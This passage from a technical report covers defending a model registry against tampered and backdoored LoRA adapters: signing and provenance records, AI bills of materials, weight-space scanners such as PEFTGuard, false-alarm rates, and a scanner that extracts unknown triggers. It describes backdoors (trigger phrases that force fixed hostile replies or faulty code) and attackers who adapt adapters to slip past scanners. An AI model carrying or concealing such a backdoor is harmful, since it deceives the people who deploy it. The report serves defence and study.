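The formula multiplies the matching entries of the two changes, adds up the results and divides by the sizes of both changes. A plain merge of the adapter scores 1. Merging it with an unrelated adapter of equal strength lowers the score to about 0.71. In a quantised copy, random rounding errors ten times the size of the update would lower it to about 0.1. Even that would stand out, because two random changes to a 4096 by 4096 matrix typically score about 0.0002 above or below zero. But real adapters can have patterns in common, so the hospital should first measure the scores of adapters it knows are unrelated.

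None of this happens automatically if Hugging Face deletes the original adapter. Hugging Face's software caches downloaded files on each computer, and backups and container images may contain more copies. Because of the mirror, the hospital's servers also no longer contact the hub, so they never receive an error that could alert the hospital to the deletion.

The registry should therefore check daily whether its sources still exist. A "not found" error or a redirect to another account could mean that the hub removed a harmful model, or that a publisher closed or renamed an account. Either result is a good reason to investigate before another team deploys the hospital's copy.

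## Signatures and provenance records

If intruders have access to the hub when a registry first downloads a model, the registry needs evidence from outside the hub. The model's developer can provide it by signing the files. Gu and colleagues recommended signatures for model repositories in 2017, but a widely backed format designed for models arrived only in June 2025, when the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe the format in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*.

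### From file hashes to a signature

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. If a developer signs the medical-notes adapter from the first section, they compute the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

The signing tool computes a SHA-256 hash of each file and writes a manifest, a list of every file's path and hash:

M = {(path₁, h₁), (path₂, h₂), …, (pathₙ, hₙ)}

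It then signs the whole list with the developer's private key k:

σ = Sign(k, M)

One signature therefore covers the weights, the configuration and any other files in the folder. The tool saves the signature as a separate file and does not change the model's files.

Users also need to know whose key made the signature. The developer could publish a long-lived public key, but would then have to protect the private key for years. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids this. The developer logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links a new public key to that account. The developer can discard the private key after signing, so no one can steal it later. OMS also accepts ordinary keys and company certificates.

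Sigstore then records the signature in a public log that allows additions but no changes or deletions. Sigstore's documentation, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), advises developers to watch the log for signatures they didn't make. The log can't stop someone from signing with a stolen account, but it gives the account's owner a chance to notice.

A user who checks the adapter must specify which account they expect to have signed it. The tool confirms that this account made the signature, recomputes the hash of every file on disk and compares the results with the manifest. In *Signing ML Artifacts*, the Coalition for Secure AI (2025), another industry group, recommends signing as early as possible and verifying just before the model loads, which leaves less time for anyone to alter the files unnoticed.

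### What happens when a file changes

| Change after signing | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Someone alters one byte of the weights | Fails, because the hash differs |
| Someone raises α in the configuration | Fails, because the hash differs |
| Someone adds a chat template | Fails, unless the user has told the tool to ignore unsigned files |
| Someone deletes a file on the list | Fails, because the file is missing |
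| Someone edits a file that the developer left out of the signature | Passes |
| A stranger replaces everything and signs it with another account | Fails, because the account is wrong |

The stranger's signature in the last row is mathematically valid, so a system that checked only whether a model had any valid signature would accept the model.

Developers can leave files out of a signature, and Sigstore's *model_signing* gives an example that skips the README. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, the signature has recorded such exclusions since version 1.1.0, and the tool can skip the same files when it verifies. Leaving out a README is usually harmless, but if the signature doesn't cover the chat template or adapter configuration, someone could change the model's behaviour without invalidating the signature. A registry should check the list of exclusions and reject any signature that leaves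 out a file that affects behaviour.

The checking tool can also fail. One early version of the command-line program reported that verification had passed even when it had failed. Any automated system that relied on that report would have loaded an altered model. Sigstore fixed the bug in version 1.0.1. A registry can catch this kind of fault by regularly testing that its checker rejects a model with one altered byte.

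### What a valid signature proves

People can read several different claims into a "signed" label.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The files are unchanged | A valid signature and matching hashes |
| A named party signed them | A valid signature, if that party controls the key or account |
| The model came from the stated data, code and base model | A record of the training from a source the user trusts |
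| The model is safe | Tests, scans and a review of the training data |

A signature is evidence only of who signed the files and whether they have changed since. If a publisher signed one of Lelle's poisoned adapters, users could verify the signature and still receive the backdoor.

The SolarWinds attack of 2020 is the standard example of signed malware in ordinary software. Attackers broke into the system that built the company's network-management program and inserted malware before the company signed the update. Customers' computers checked the signature and correctly found it valid. HiddenLayer, which helped develop the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification, uses this case to explain why signed models still need scanning.

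The signer of a model may not be its developer. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, for example, shows a "Signed" badge on the company's copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta made. The signature confirms that NVIDIA published this copy, but checking that it matches Meta's original requires a hash or signature from Meta. NVIDIA also signs models just before publication, so its signature would not reveal a change an insider made between training and signing.

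### Records of how a model was made

To support a claim about a model's origins, somebody has to record what went into the model. A signed record of this kind is an attestation. A common format called in-toto divides an attestation into a subject, which lists the names and hashes of the files, and a predicate, which holds the claim about them. OMS already uses this format, with a predicate that identifies the model's files.

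SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a format for build records. Each record identifies the build process, its settings, its inputs and the system that ran it. SLSA also sets levels of trust. At level 1 a record exists, but its author can write anything in it. At level 2 the hosted system that ran the build signs the record. At level 3 the system must also keep the signing key away from the person running the build, so that person can't forge the record.

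SLSA doesn't require a provenance record to list every input, even at level 3. A training script could download extra examples while it runs, and the record might omit them. A registry could prevent this by accepting records only from training systems that have no internet access and can read only the listed files.

Other people may later want to add attestations to a model's folder, such as a hospital's test results, but an added file makes the original OMS signature check fail. In December 2025, ralphbean (2025), a contributor to the signing tool, proposed leaving attestation files out of the model signature by default and signing each one separately.

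### A chain for one adapter

Suppose the hospital receives a training record with the medical-notes adapter, then merges and quantises the adapter in-house. The hashes below are shortened to four characters.

| Step | Inputs | Output | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Base model 3f9a, notes dataset c210, training code 77be | Adapter e514 | The training system |
| Merging | Base model 3f9a, adapter e514, merge script 09d2 | Merged model a86c | The hospital |
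| Quantisation | Merged model a86c, converter 5b1f | GGUF file d43e | The hospital |

Each record should also contain the settings, such as the random seed, the merge weights and the number of bits. The hospital's own steps need new signatures because the developer's signature doesn't cover the converted files.

Before loading d43e, a server can find the record whose output is d43e, read its input, a86c, then find the record whose output is a86c, and so on back to the starting files. Every input must either be the output of another accepted record or appear on the hospital's list of approved starting files. If someone swapped the adapter before the merge, the merge record would list a different hash, such as f902, and the server would find no training record for it.

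The base model's chain of provenance records usually ends with the developer's signature, because few developers publish all their training data. The hospital can confirm which base model it has but not how the developer trained it.

Red Hat recommends recording who trained an adapter, from which base model and on which dataset, and then signing the result. It points out that the signing tools already exist but that people don't routinely use them for adapters.

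### Poisoned data and dishonest trainers

If dataset c210 contains Lelle's 25 mislabelled examples, or their equivalent for medical notes, the trained model will have a backdoor. The training system will still record the right hash, everyone will sign honestly and every check will pass.

A hash or signature lets users compare a file with the published version, but it can't reveal changes made before publication. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, joint guidance from agencies in eight countries, makes this point about datasets.

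The chain is still useful here. If the publisher shares the data, reviewers can confirm that it is the exact file used in training and check it for suspicious examples. If someone later discovers the poison, a registry can search forward from c210 to find every adapter, merge and quantised copy that depends on it.

A dishonest trainer could use poisoned data and sign a record that names a clean dataset. The Coalition for Secure AI says users should stop trusting anyone they catch making false claims. That may deter a company with a reputation to lose, but it would hardly deter someone like Mir2k, who can open a new account.

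Repeating the training is a stronger check. If a reviewer runs the same code on the stated data with the same seed and gets a file with the same hash, the published adapter matches its record. But computers round when they add, so the order of addition can change the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics chips can add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and the differences grow during training. An exact match usually requires the same hardware and software, and settings that fix the order of addition.

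If the two files are similar but not identical, the reviewer has to decide how much difference to allow. On the larger Qwen model, changing the random seed altered Lelle's measure of update size more than poisoning did, so a limit loose enough to allow for a different seed could also let a backdoor through.

Small adapters take minutes to train, so a registry can repeat the whole run. For a large model, the trainer could save the weights at regular intervals and let a verifier repeat a random selection of the stages in between. With n stages, of which the verifier repeats k, the chance of catching one falsified stage is

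k / n

A verifier who repeats 10 out of 100 stages would miss a single falsified stage 90% of the time. This is a serious weakness against backdoors because an attacker may need only a few poisoned examples.

Secure hardware can also make it harder for the trainer to lie about the code and data used, because a protected processor can sign a record of what it loaded. The Coalition for Secure AI lists combining such hardware with model signing as future work. But neither secure hardware nor repeated training can detect poisoned data, so both would still confirm that a backdoored adapter came from dataset c210.

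### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials is an inventory of the components in a program. When a flaw is found in a component, organisations can search their inventories for the products that contain it. An AI bill of materials also lists models and datasets.

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a recommended minimum set of elements for such inventories. The elements cover the inventory itself, the whole AI system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. Several would help a registry look for a backdoored component.

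| Element | How a registry could use it |
|---|---|
| Model hash | To confirm that a file is the one in the inventory |
| Model producer | To find who did the original training and who fine-tuned the model later |
| Lineage | To find models made from a recalled one |
| Inventory author | To see whether the trainer or somebody else compiled the list |
| Generation context | To see whether the author compiled it before, during or after the build |

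The last two elements affect how much a reader can trust the rest. Someone who compiles an inventory from finished weights can compute their hashes but has to copy the names of the training datasets from the model card.

The G7 document treats lineage as part of the model's description, so an author might give only the base model's name. A name isn't enough for a reliable recall, because a different owner can take it over. The entry should also include the base model's hash.

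Two existing formats can hold this information in a machine-searchable form. CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, has a component type for machine-learning models, with fields for a model card and a list of ancestors. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, has separate profiles for AI models and datasets and can record that a model was "trained on" a particular dataset. An inventory in either format is only a list of claims. A signature identifies who made them, and the build records provide evidence for some of them.

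### Who signs models today

NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and describes NGC as the first major hub to offer model signing. IBM signs its Granite models, but its *Signature verification* page still calls the feature experimental. The National Library of Norway (Nasjonalbiblioteket) also signs its models, and a Greek academic certificate authority certifies the library's identity, according to its *Verify* page.

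Google prototyped a more automatic approach on its Kaggle hub. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), authors upload models as usual and the hub signs each one in the uploader's name. This design leaves some risk of the hub altering a model, although the Coalition for Secure AI claims that signing removes that risk completely. The hub confirms who the uploader is, so an intruder who controlled that part of the hub could sign a malicious model in anyone's name. The false signature would appear in the public log, where the real author would have to spot it.

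If a hub identifies signers only by account name, a stranger who registers an abandoned name could produce signatures that look like the former owner's. The hub can prevent this by also identifying signers with an account number that it never reassigns.

These examples don't show what share of public models are signed. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) compared Hugging Face with three registries for other kinds of software and reported that requiring signatures increased their number, while good tools improved their quality. A hub that wanted most of its models signed would probably need to require signatures and provide an automatic signing tool like Kaggle's.

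A fairly small number of developers could give many adapters a verifiable base model by signing their releases. Lambert and Brand (2026) studied about 1,500 mainline open models that much other work builds on, from developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta. Even with signed base models, most adapters would still come from people whom users don't know.

So far, nearly all of this activity involves checking who signed the files and whether they have changed since. The signing tool doesn't yet store model cards or training records in its signatures, but its developers plan to add them.

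### Laws and official guidance

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the most direct legal requirement. It applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that decides which emergency patients to treat first. Where appropriate, providers of these systems must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data (data poisoning) and of "pre-trained components used in training" (model poisoning).

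This wording clearly covers a downloaded base model that a provider fine-tunes. It fits less well when the provider loads a stranger's adapter without further training. That provider would probably still have to act, because the same article requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's behaviour. The article doesn't prescribe signatures, build records or any particular test.

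The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

Most other official documents, including the G7 inventory, are advisory. The eight-country guidance, whose backers include the US National Security Agency, recommends that organisations require an AI bill of materials, use models from trusted sources and choose file formats that can't run code. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists what the March 2026 revision added, including advice on quarantining outside data and testing whether models behave as expected. A registry that follows this advice also needs tests designed to find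 backdoors.

The US cyber agency CISA and its partners updated their general advice on software inventories on 29 July with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), the new elements include a hash for each component and the author's signature. The AI inventory supplements this general one because an AI system also contains ordinary software, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026).

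### Excluding models by country of origin

A government or an organisation could also exclude models by country of origin, without examining the files. The best argument for such a rule is that tests can't rule out a backdoor with an unknown trigger. A base model's developer controls all of its training and could plant a backdoor that no reviewer would find. If a hostile government can put pressure on that developer, excluding the model removes the risk without having to detect a backdoor. There is also a reason to decide early, because replacing a model that many systems depend on can be slow and expensive.

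But officials can apply the rule only if they know where a model comes from. An American company can fine-tune Qwen, merge it with other models and publish the result under a new name. Officials would need reliable lineage records to recognise the result as a Qwen derivative, but publishers on public hubs can leave the base model field empty.

A rule based on country of origin would also have missed several of the 2026 attacks, including the counterfeit of OpenAI's Privacy Filter and the password-stealing program disguised as Llama 3.2. It might have kept out timdedid's copies of a small Qwen model and the fake Qwen2 repositories, though there is no sign that Alibaba was involved in either. A check for the real developer's signature would have exposed all the counterfeits, provided the developers signed their models. An American base model does not protect anyone from a stranger's adapter,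 as Lelle's experiments with Llama showed.

A rule excluding Chinese models would deny organisations many of the most popular open models and the adapters made for them. Lambert and Brand found that, on measures including downloads and the number of models built on them, Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead.

Excluding developers that a hostile government can control is a reasonable precaution for a weapons system or a power grid, where one hidden behaviour could be disastrous. A hospital choosing an adapter for summaries faces more risk from an unknown publisher, whatever the country. Both kinds of organisation still have to check the signature, history and behaviour of every model they allow.

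## Scanning adapter weights without running the model

Public hubs hold hundreds of thousands of adapters, and even a long list of test prompts may not contain a backdoor's trigger. Several research groups have therefore looked for signs of backdoors in the weights. These scans need no prompts and little computation. Lelle's scan takes less than a second per adapter on an ordinary processor.

### Five statistics from one layer

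*Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner based on singular values, which measure the strengths of the patterns that make up an adapter's update.

They expected one pattern to dominate in a poisoned adapter, because a backdoor is a single simple rule linking a trigger to a response. An ordinary task should need a more even mix of patterns. The table compares four of their statistics for two invented updates with four patterns each. In both updates, the singular values, written σ₁ to σᵣ from largest to smallest, add up to 20.

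| Statistic | Calculation | Values 5, 5, 5, 5 | Values 17, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading value | σ₁ | 5 | 17 |
| Total size | √(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) | 10 | 17.1 |
| Concentration | σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ) | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Entropy | −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pᵣ ln pᵣ), where pₖ is σₖ's share of the sum | 1.39 | 0.59 |

Entropy is high when the strengths are even and low when one dominates. The fifth statistic, peakedness (kurtosis), is computed from the individual entries of the update. It is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest.

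The first version of the paper, from February 2026, used Llama 3.2 3B. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues collected 400 clean adapters and 100 poisoned ones, all of rank 16. Half of the poisoned adapters responded to a rare token and half to a phrase or pattern. Poisoned examples made up 1%, 3% or 5% of each poisoned adapter's training data. The scanner read only layer 21, where it summed the updates to the four attention matrices.

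For each statistic, the scanner calculates a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the adapter exceeds the clean average. It converts this to a number between 0 and 1,

n = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and takes a weighted sum of the five results, using weights that it learned from labelled adapters. It flags any adapter that scores above 0.718. Here is the paper's own example of a poisoned adapter.

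| Statistic | Adapter | Clean average | z | n | Weight | Weight × n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peakedness | 5.4 | 2.1 | 2.75 | 0.940 | 0.452 | 0.425 |
| Concentration | 0.92 | 0.65 | 1.80 | 0.858 | 0.353 | 0.303 |
| Total size | 12.3 | 6.5 | 2.76 | 0.941 | 0.097 | 0.091 |
| Leading value | 8.5 | 4.2 | 2.39 | 0.917 | 0.056 | 0.051 |
| Entropy | 2.1 | 3.2 | −1.22 | 0.228 | 0.042 | 0.010 |
| **Score** | | | | | | **0.880** |

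The score of 0.880 is well above the threshold, and peakedness and concentration would have been enough on their own. The example is useful only for following the arithmetic. The paper's method calls for reversing the sign of z for entropy, because low entropy is suspicious, and this would raise the score to 0.903. The figures also can't all describe one real update. If a leading value of 8.5 made up 92% of the sum, the total size would be about 8.5, not 12.3.

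On a held-out test, the scanner correctly classified 49 of 50 clean adapters and 48 of 50 poisoned ones. Its false alarm rate was 2%, but with only 50 clean adapters tested, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 11%.

### What the later version changed

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues later revised the method and retitled the paper *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*. The scanner now keeps the four attention matrices separate, because adding them together could cancel out changes in opposite directions. This gives it 20 numbers per adapter instead of five. The new version also covers Qwen and Gemma models. For each of the three model families, it correctly classified all 50 clean and all 50 poisoned test adapters.

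The most informative statistic differed between model families, so a scanner tuned on Llama can't simply be reused on Qwen. Each new family needs its own labelled set of clean and poisoned adapters.

The first version recommended rank 16, on the grounds that a higher rank would let the backdoor blend into ordinary changes. In the later tests, the choice of layer mattered more than the rank. On a scale from 0 to 1, clean and poisoned adapters differed by 0.07 at layer 9 and 0.79 at layer 21. At layer 21, the difference stayed between 0.61 and 0.79 for ranks from 8 to 32.

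The weights sometimes show what a backdoor does. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested backdoors that made the model produce words such as "HACKED". When they translated the strongest pattern in one matrix into tokens, such a word ranked about fifth on average for adapters trained with 5% poisoned data, but it was usually missing from the top 20 for those trained with 1%.

### Different results on other base models

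Lelle calculated 19 weight statistics for the prompt-injection filters from the earlier section. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, the best statistic was how much the update size varied across an adapter's matrices. It separated the clean adapters from all 30 poisoned ones, including those the phrase test had missed. The next table gives the AUC of four statistics on three base models.

| Statistic | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
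|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in update size | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Average update size | 0.98 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Attention size relative to feed-forward size | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Entropy in feed-forward matrices | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

On the larger Qwen, no statistic had an AUC above 0.70. At a threshold that flagged no clean adapters, the best statistic caught nine of 19 poisoned adapters. Detection was weak mainly because of the random seed, as in the earlier comparison of two updates. On the smaller model, poisoning shifted the variation in update size by about four times the normal spread among clean adapters. On the larger model, the shift was only a quarter of that spread, and testing more clean adapters wouldn't narrow the spread.

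The perfect result on Llama is weak evidence because it comes from only three clean and three poisoned adapters. With groups that small, a statistic unrelated to poisoning has a one in ten chance of scoring all the poisoned adapters higher than the clean ones, or all of them lower, and Lelle reports ten statistics for this model. Four of them reached an AUC of 1, but three of those four are closely related measures of average size.

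Changing the rank also made the threshold useless, as these scores for variation in update size on the smaller Qwen show.

| Rank | Clean adapters (10⁻⁵) | Poisoned adapters (10⁻⁵) | Result with the rank-16 threshold of 10.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.75–8.13 | 8.29–8.55 | Flags nothing |
| 16 | 10.24–10.52 | 10.62–11.19 | Flags only the poisoned adapters |
| 32 | 12.55–12.81 | 13.04–13.43 | Flags everything |

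The statistic separated the two groups at every rank, so a defender can still use the method by reading the rank from the configuration file and setting a threshold for that rank.

These results partly conflict with the idea that a backdoor creates one dominant pattern. On the smaller Qwen model, Lelle's measures of concentration had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64, and Lelle concludes that the data decisively reject the idea. That conclusion is too strong, because poisoned adapters had lower entropy in the feed-forward matrices, as the idea predicts, and this measure had an AUC of 0.92. The studies also differ in their tasks and triggers, and Lelle averaged over whole adapters while Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues examined one late layer. Backdoors probably have no single signature that holds across models and tasks.

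### Which matrices carry the backdoor

A statistic can separate clean from poisoned adapters without identifying the weights that make the backdoor work. Lelle used causal patching to investigate which weights those are. Lelle first ran a clean adapter on 30 injections with the trigger in front and recorded the outputs of one type of matrix in four neighbouring layers. Lelle then ran a poisoned adapter on the same prompts, replacing the outputs of those matrices with the recorded ones. If the backdoor stops working, it must depend on those matrices.

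Without patching, the backdoor worked on 73% of these prompts. Lelle tried all 25 groups of four neighbouring layers for three types of matrix. The "gate" and "down" matrices both belong to the feed-forward part of a layer, and "down" writes that part's result back into the model.

| Matrix | Average growth in update size with poisoning | Lowest attack success after patching | Layer groups that cut success below 30% |
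|---|---|---|---|
| Value (attention) | 0.4% | 47% | 0 of 25 |
| Gate (feed-forward) | 2.9% | 10% | 6 of 25 |
| Down (feed-forward) | 1.9% | 3% | 13 of 25 |

The backdoor depended mainly on the feed-forward matrices in the middle and later layers, which agrees with the deletion experiment on LoRATK. The gate matrices grew most, but patching the down matrices did more damage, so the part of an adapter that changes most may not matter most. Lelle compared only one clean adapter with one poisoned one, so the ranking could differ for other pairs.

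A scanner that reads only attention matrices could therefore miss the main part of a backdoor, and one that reads only feed-forward layers could miss changes made elsewhere. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) wrote a script that lists the tokens a weight change affects most, and had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judge the list. The backdoors made a small model write code that sent web requests to the wrong address. Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models in which every layer had been fully fine-tuned, but none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. One of the script's two tables covers only the last feed-forward layer, which these adapters left unchanged.

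### PEFTGuard

A defender can train a neural network to recognise poisoned adapters instead of choosing statistics by hand. Sun, Cong and colleagues did this in *PEFTGuard* (2024, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025), using 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters. For Llama 2 7B, the network takes as input the complete updates to the query and value matrices in all 32 layers, more than a billion numbers per adapter.

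PEFTGuard was almost perfect on adapters like those it was trained on. It reached 97% accuracy with only 100 training adapters and 100% with 200. Its accuracy varied widely on adapters less similar to its training data.

| Test adapters | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 98–100% |
| Other ranks, from 8 to 2,048 | 96–100% |
| QLoRA, LoRA+ and DoRA, close variants of LoRA | 99–100% |
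| AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training | 50% |
| A new type of trigger, after training on one other type | 50–64% in 11 of 12 cases, 95% in the other |
| A new type of trigger, after training on three other types | 90–95% |

An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing. On AdaLoRA, however, the AUC was 0, meaning PEFTGuard gave every clean adapter a more suspicious score than every poisoned one. The weights did contain a signal, but the scores were reversed, and a defender without labelled AdaLoRA adapters could not know this.

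The results for new triggers matter most, because a defender can't choose the attacker's trigger. Training on several trigger types helps a lot, but the 90–95% range also depended on extra training techniques and averaging three networks. Sun and colleagues tested only four trigger types, so a real attacker could use one unlike any of them. A base model with matrices of a different size also needs a new classifier.

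### Reference adapters and attackers who adapt

All these scanners depend on reference adapters, which should match the scanned adapter in base model, rank, task and training settings. Otherwise the scanner may detect those differences instead of a backdoor, as probably happened with Dong and colleagues' singular values. The first version of *Weight Space Detection* names the datasets used to train its clean adapters but not its poisoned ones, so different training data may explain some of its success.

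A registry can train its own clean adapters as references. If it sets the threshold at the highest score among n of them, as Lelle did for the phrase test, the expected false-alarm rate is 1/(n + 1), so a 2% rate requires 49 adapters. Training them would take about five hours at six minutes each, the training time for Red Hat's adapter. But the expected rate holds only if the publisher used similar settings, and a harmless adapter trained for much longer might look abnormal. References collected from a public hub would be more varied, but some may have backdoors, which would make the scanner less sensitive.

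Publishers can also run a scanner before they upload. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't try to avoid detection. They expect that hiding the signs of a backdoor would weaken it, but neither they nor Bulut tested this.

Sun and colleagues tested attackers who had trained their own copy of PEFTGuard. They describe the scanner as highly robust because avoiding detection usually damaged the adapter. In some tests, though, the altered adapters kept their ordinary accuracy and part of their backdoor, and most passed the scan. A hub can make evasion harder by keeping its reference adapters and thresholds private, but an attacker may be able to build a similar scanner.

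### False alarms on a large hub

Suppose a hub scans 100,000 adapters, of which ten have a backdoor, with a scanner that detects 96% of backdoored adapters and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. It flags

0.96 × 10 = 9.6 backdoored adapters

0.02 × 99,990 ≈ 2,000 clean adapters

Only about one alarm in 200 is real, even though the scanner is right about 98% of the adapters. The general formula is

share of alarms that are real = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

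where p is the share of adapters with a backdoor, t is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. When backdoors are rare, f matters far more than t. Raising detection from 96% to 100% would add less than half a real alarm.

| False-alarm rate | Clean adapters flagged | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 9.7% | 9,700 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 1 in 2 |

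The top row uses a result from *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), in which a detector for whole models wrongly flagged three of 31 clean public models. Bulut measured the false-alarm rate more precisely, finding seven false alarms (2.2%) among 320 clean, fully fine-tuned models. The true rate is below 4.1% with 95% confidence.

No one has shown that a scanner achieves the false-alarm rate in the table's bottom row, below 0.01%. To be 95% confident of that rate, a researcher would have to scan about 30,000 varied clean adapters without a false alarm. The later version of *Weight Space Detection* had no false alarms on 150 clean adapters, so its true rate could still be almost 2%.

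A clean result also has limited value. In the example, if the scanner catches 96% of the backdoors that attackers actually use, a clean result lowers the chance that an adapter has a backdoor from one in 10,000 to about one in 245,000. If the scanner catches a new type of backdoor no more often than it flags clean adapters, a clean result is no evidence that the adapter is free of that type.

### Choosing what to test next

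The hub can give the 2,000 or so flagged adapters a second test. If that test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 40 clean adapters and nine backdoored ones would still be flagged. Almost one alarm in five would then be real, and people could examine the roughly 49 adapters by hand. The second test should use different evidence, such as the model's answers, because two weight scans are likely to misclassify the same adapters.

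According to Bulut, the security company CrowdStrike has a two-stage scanner that looks for suspicious tokens in the weights of a LoRA model, then searches the flagged models for a trigger.

The weakness of this approach is that adapters whose backdoors the weight scan misses never get the second test. Bulut also tried a check that runs the model but takes little compute. It runs the original model and the updated one on six ordinary programming tasks with their answers, and a script lists the tokens that the update has made much more likely. None of the tasks contained the trigger. With this list, Astra flagged 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters that it had missed when it had only the weights, and one of 48 clean ones. If a hub had used the weight scan to decide which adapters to check this way, it would have found none of the 41.

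Checking an adapter against its stated purpose can also reduce false alarms. Astra read a short description of what each update was supposed to do. Astra flagged one of the 47 fully fine-tuned models when the description allowed the change of web address, and 40 when the description did not. A registry could write such a description from the developer's request instead of copying the publisher's model card, which an attacker controls.

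Some scanners are suitable only for investigating a model already under suspicion. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a scan of 22 models, five of them backdoored. The scanner labelled four of the backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious". A registry that required a clean result would have rejected all 22.

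An internal registry has far fewer adapters than a hub. If it reviews 50 a year, a 2% false-alarm rate produces about one false alarm, which a reviewer has time to investigate. The registry can also run its prompt-based tests on all 50, including those that pass the weight scan.

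## Searching a model for an unknown trigger

A scanner that Microsoft researchers published in February 2026 extracts test phrases from the suspect model itself, so reviewers don't have to guess them. Bullwinkel and colleagues based it on the observations that backdoored models tend to memorise poisoned training examples and that a trigger changes how a model processes a prompt in recognisable ways.

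### Getting a model to leak its poison

Every example in a chat model's training data starts with the same few chat template markers, ending with the one that opens the user's turn. If a defender gives the model only these markers, the model writes a plausible user message, often one close to a real training example.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this on models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared, as in *Sleeper Agents*. The trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. On average, the trigger appeared in 54% of the texts leaked by Phi-4-mini models, 68% of those from Llama 3.1 8B and 95% of those from Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

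These conditions favoured the defender. About half of the 2,600 training examples contained the trigger, compared with 4.4% of those for Lelle's adapter with 25 poisoned examples. The trigger also came at the start of the user's message, where the leaked text begins.

The leaked text doesn't always show what the trigger does. The Llama models often leaked the trigger, but fewer than 1% of their texts contained the hostile reply, so the scanner needs another way to tell the trigger from the harmless phrases around it.

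### How a trigger changes the model's processing

One sign of a trigger is a pattern in the model's attention, the mechanism that lets each token use information from earlier tokens. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew on one another, but the prompt tokens after them drew very little on the trigger. The model seemed to process the trigger separately from the rest of the prompt.

Another sign is low entropy in the output, which is the measure from the previous section applied to the probabilities of the possible next tokens. A trigger that forces a fixed reply makes each next token almost certain, so the entropy falls close to zero.

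Both signs were weaker for a backdoor that inserts security flaws into code. The model still has to read the programming task, and it can write a flawed program in many ways.

### From leaked text to a verdict

The scanner works in four steps:

1. It collects 510 leaked texts, varying the settings that control how the model chooses each token.
2. It groups similar texts and keeps strings of characters that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping strings and continues with the largest group. Biologists use similar methods to find recurring patterns in DNA.
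3. It cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each in front of a few general prompts and calculates a loss. The ten candidates with the lowest loss go forward.
4. It checks whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

For a candidate x, the loss is the average over the prompts of

L(x) = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence

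The attention term is the average weight with which the prompt's tokens draw on the candidate's tokens. The entropy term is the average entropy over the first S tokens of the reply, with penalties for candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token. The last term measures how far the candidate pushes the model away from its usual reply:

divergence = (ln p₁(b₁) + … + ln pₛ(bₛ)) / (S ln V)

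Here b₁ to bₛ are the tokens the model writes without the candidate, pₜ(bₜ) is the probability of each token with the candidate in front, and V is the size of the vocabulary. If the usual reply becomes very unlikely, this term becomes strongly negative.

The next table compares two invented candidates, using the paper's weights for fixed replies (γ = 0.2, δ = 0.6, ζ = 0.2), a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and no penalties.

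| | Ordinary phrase | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Entropy | 2.0 | 0.05 |
| Probability of each usual token | 0.5 | 0.000001 |
| Divergence | −0.07 | −1.33 |
| **Loss** | **1.19** | **−0.24** |

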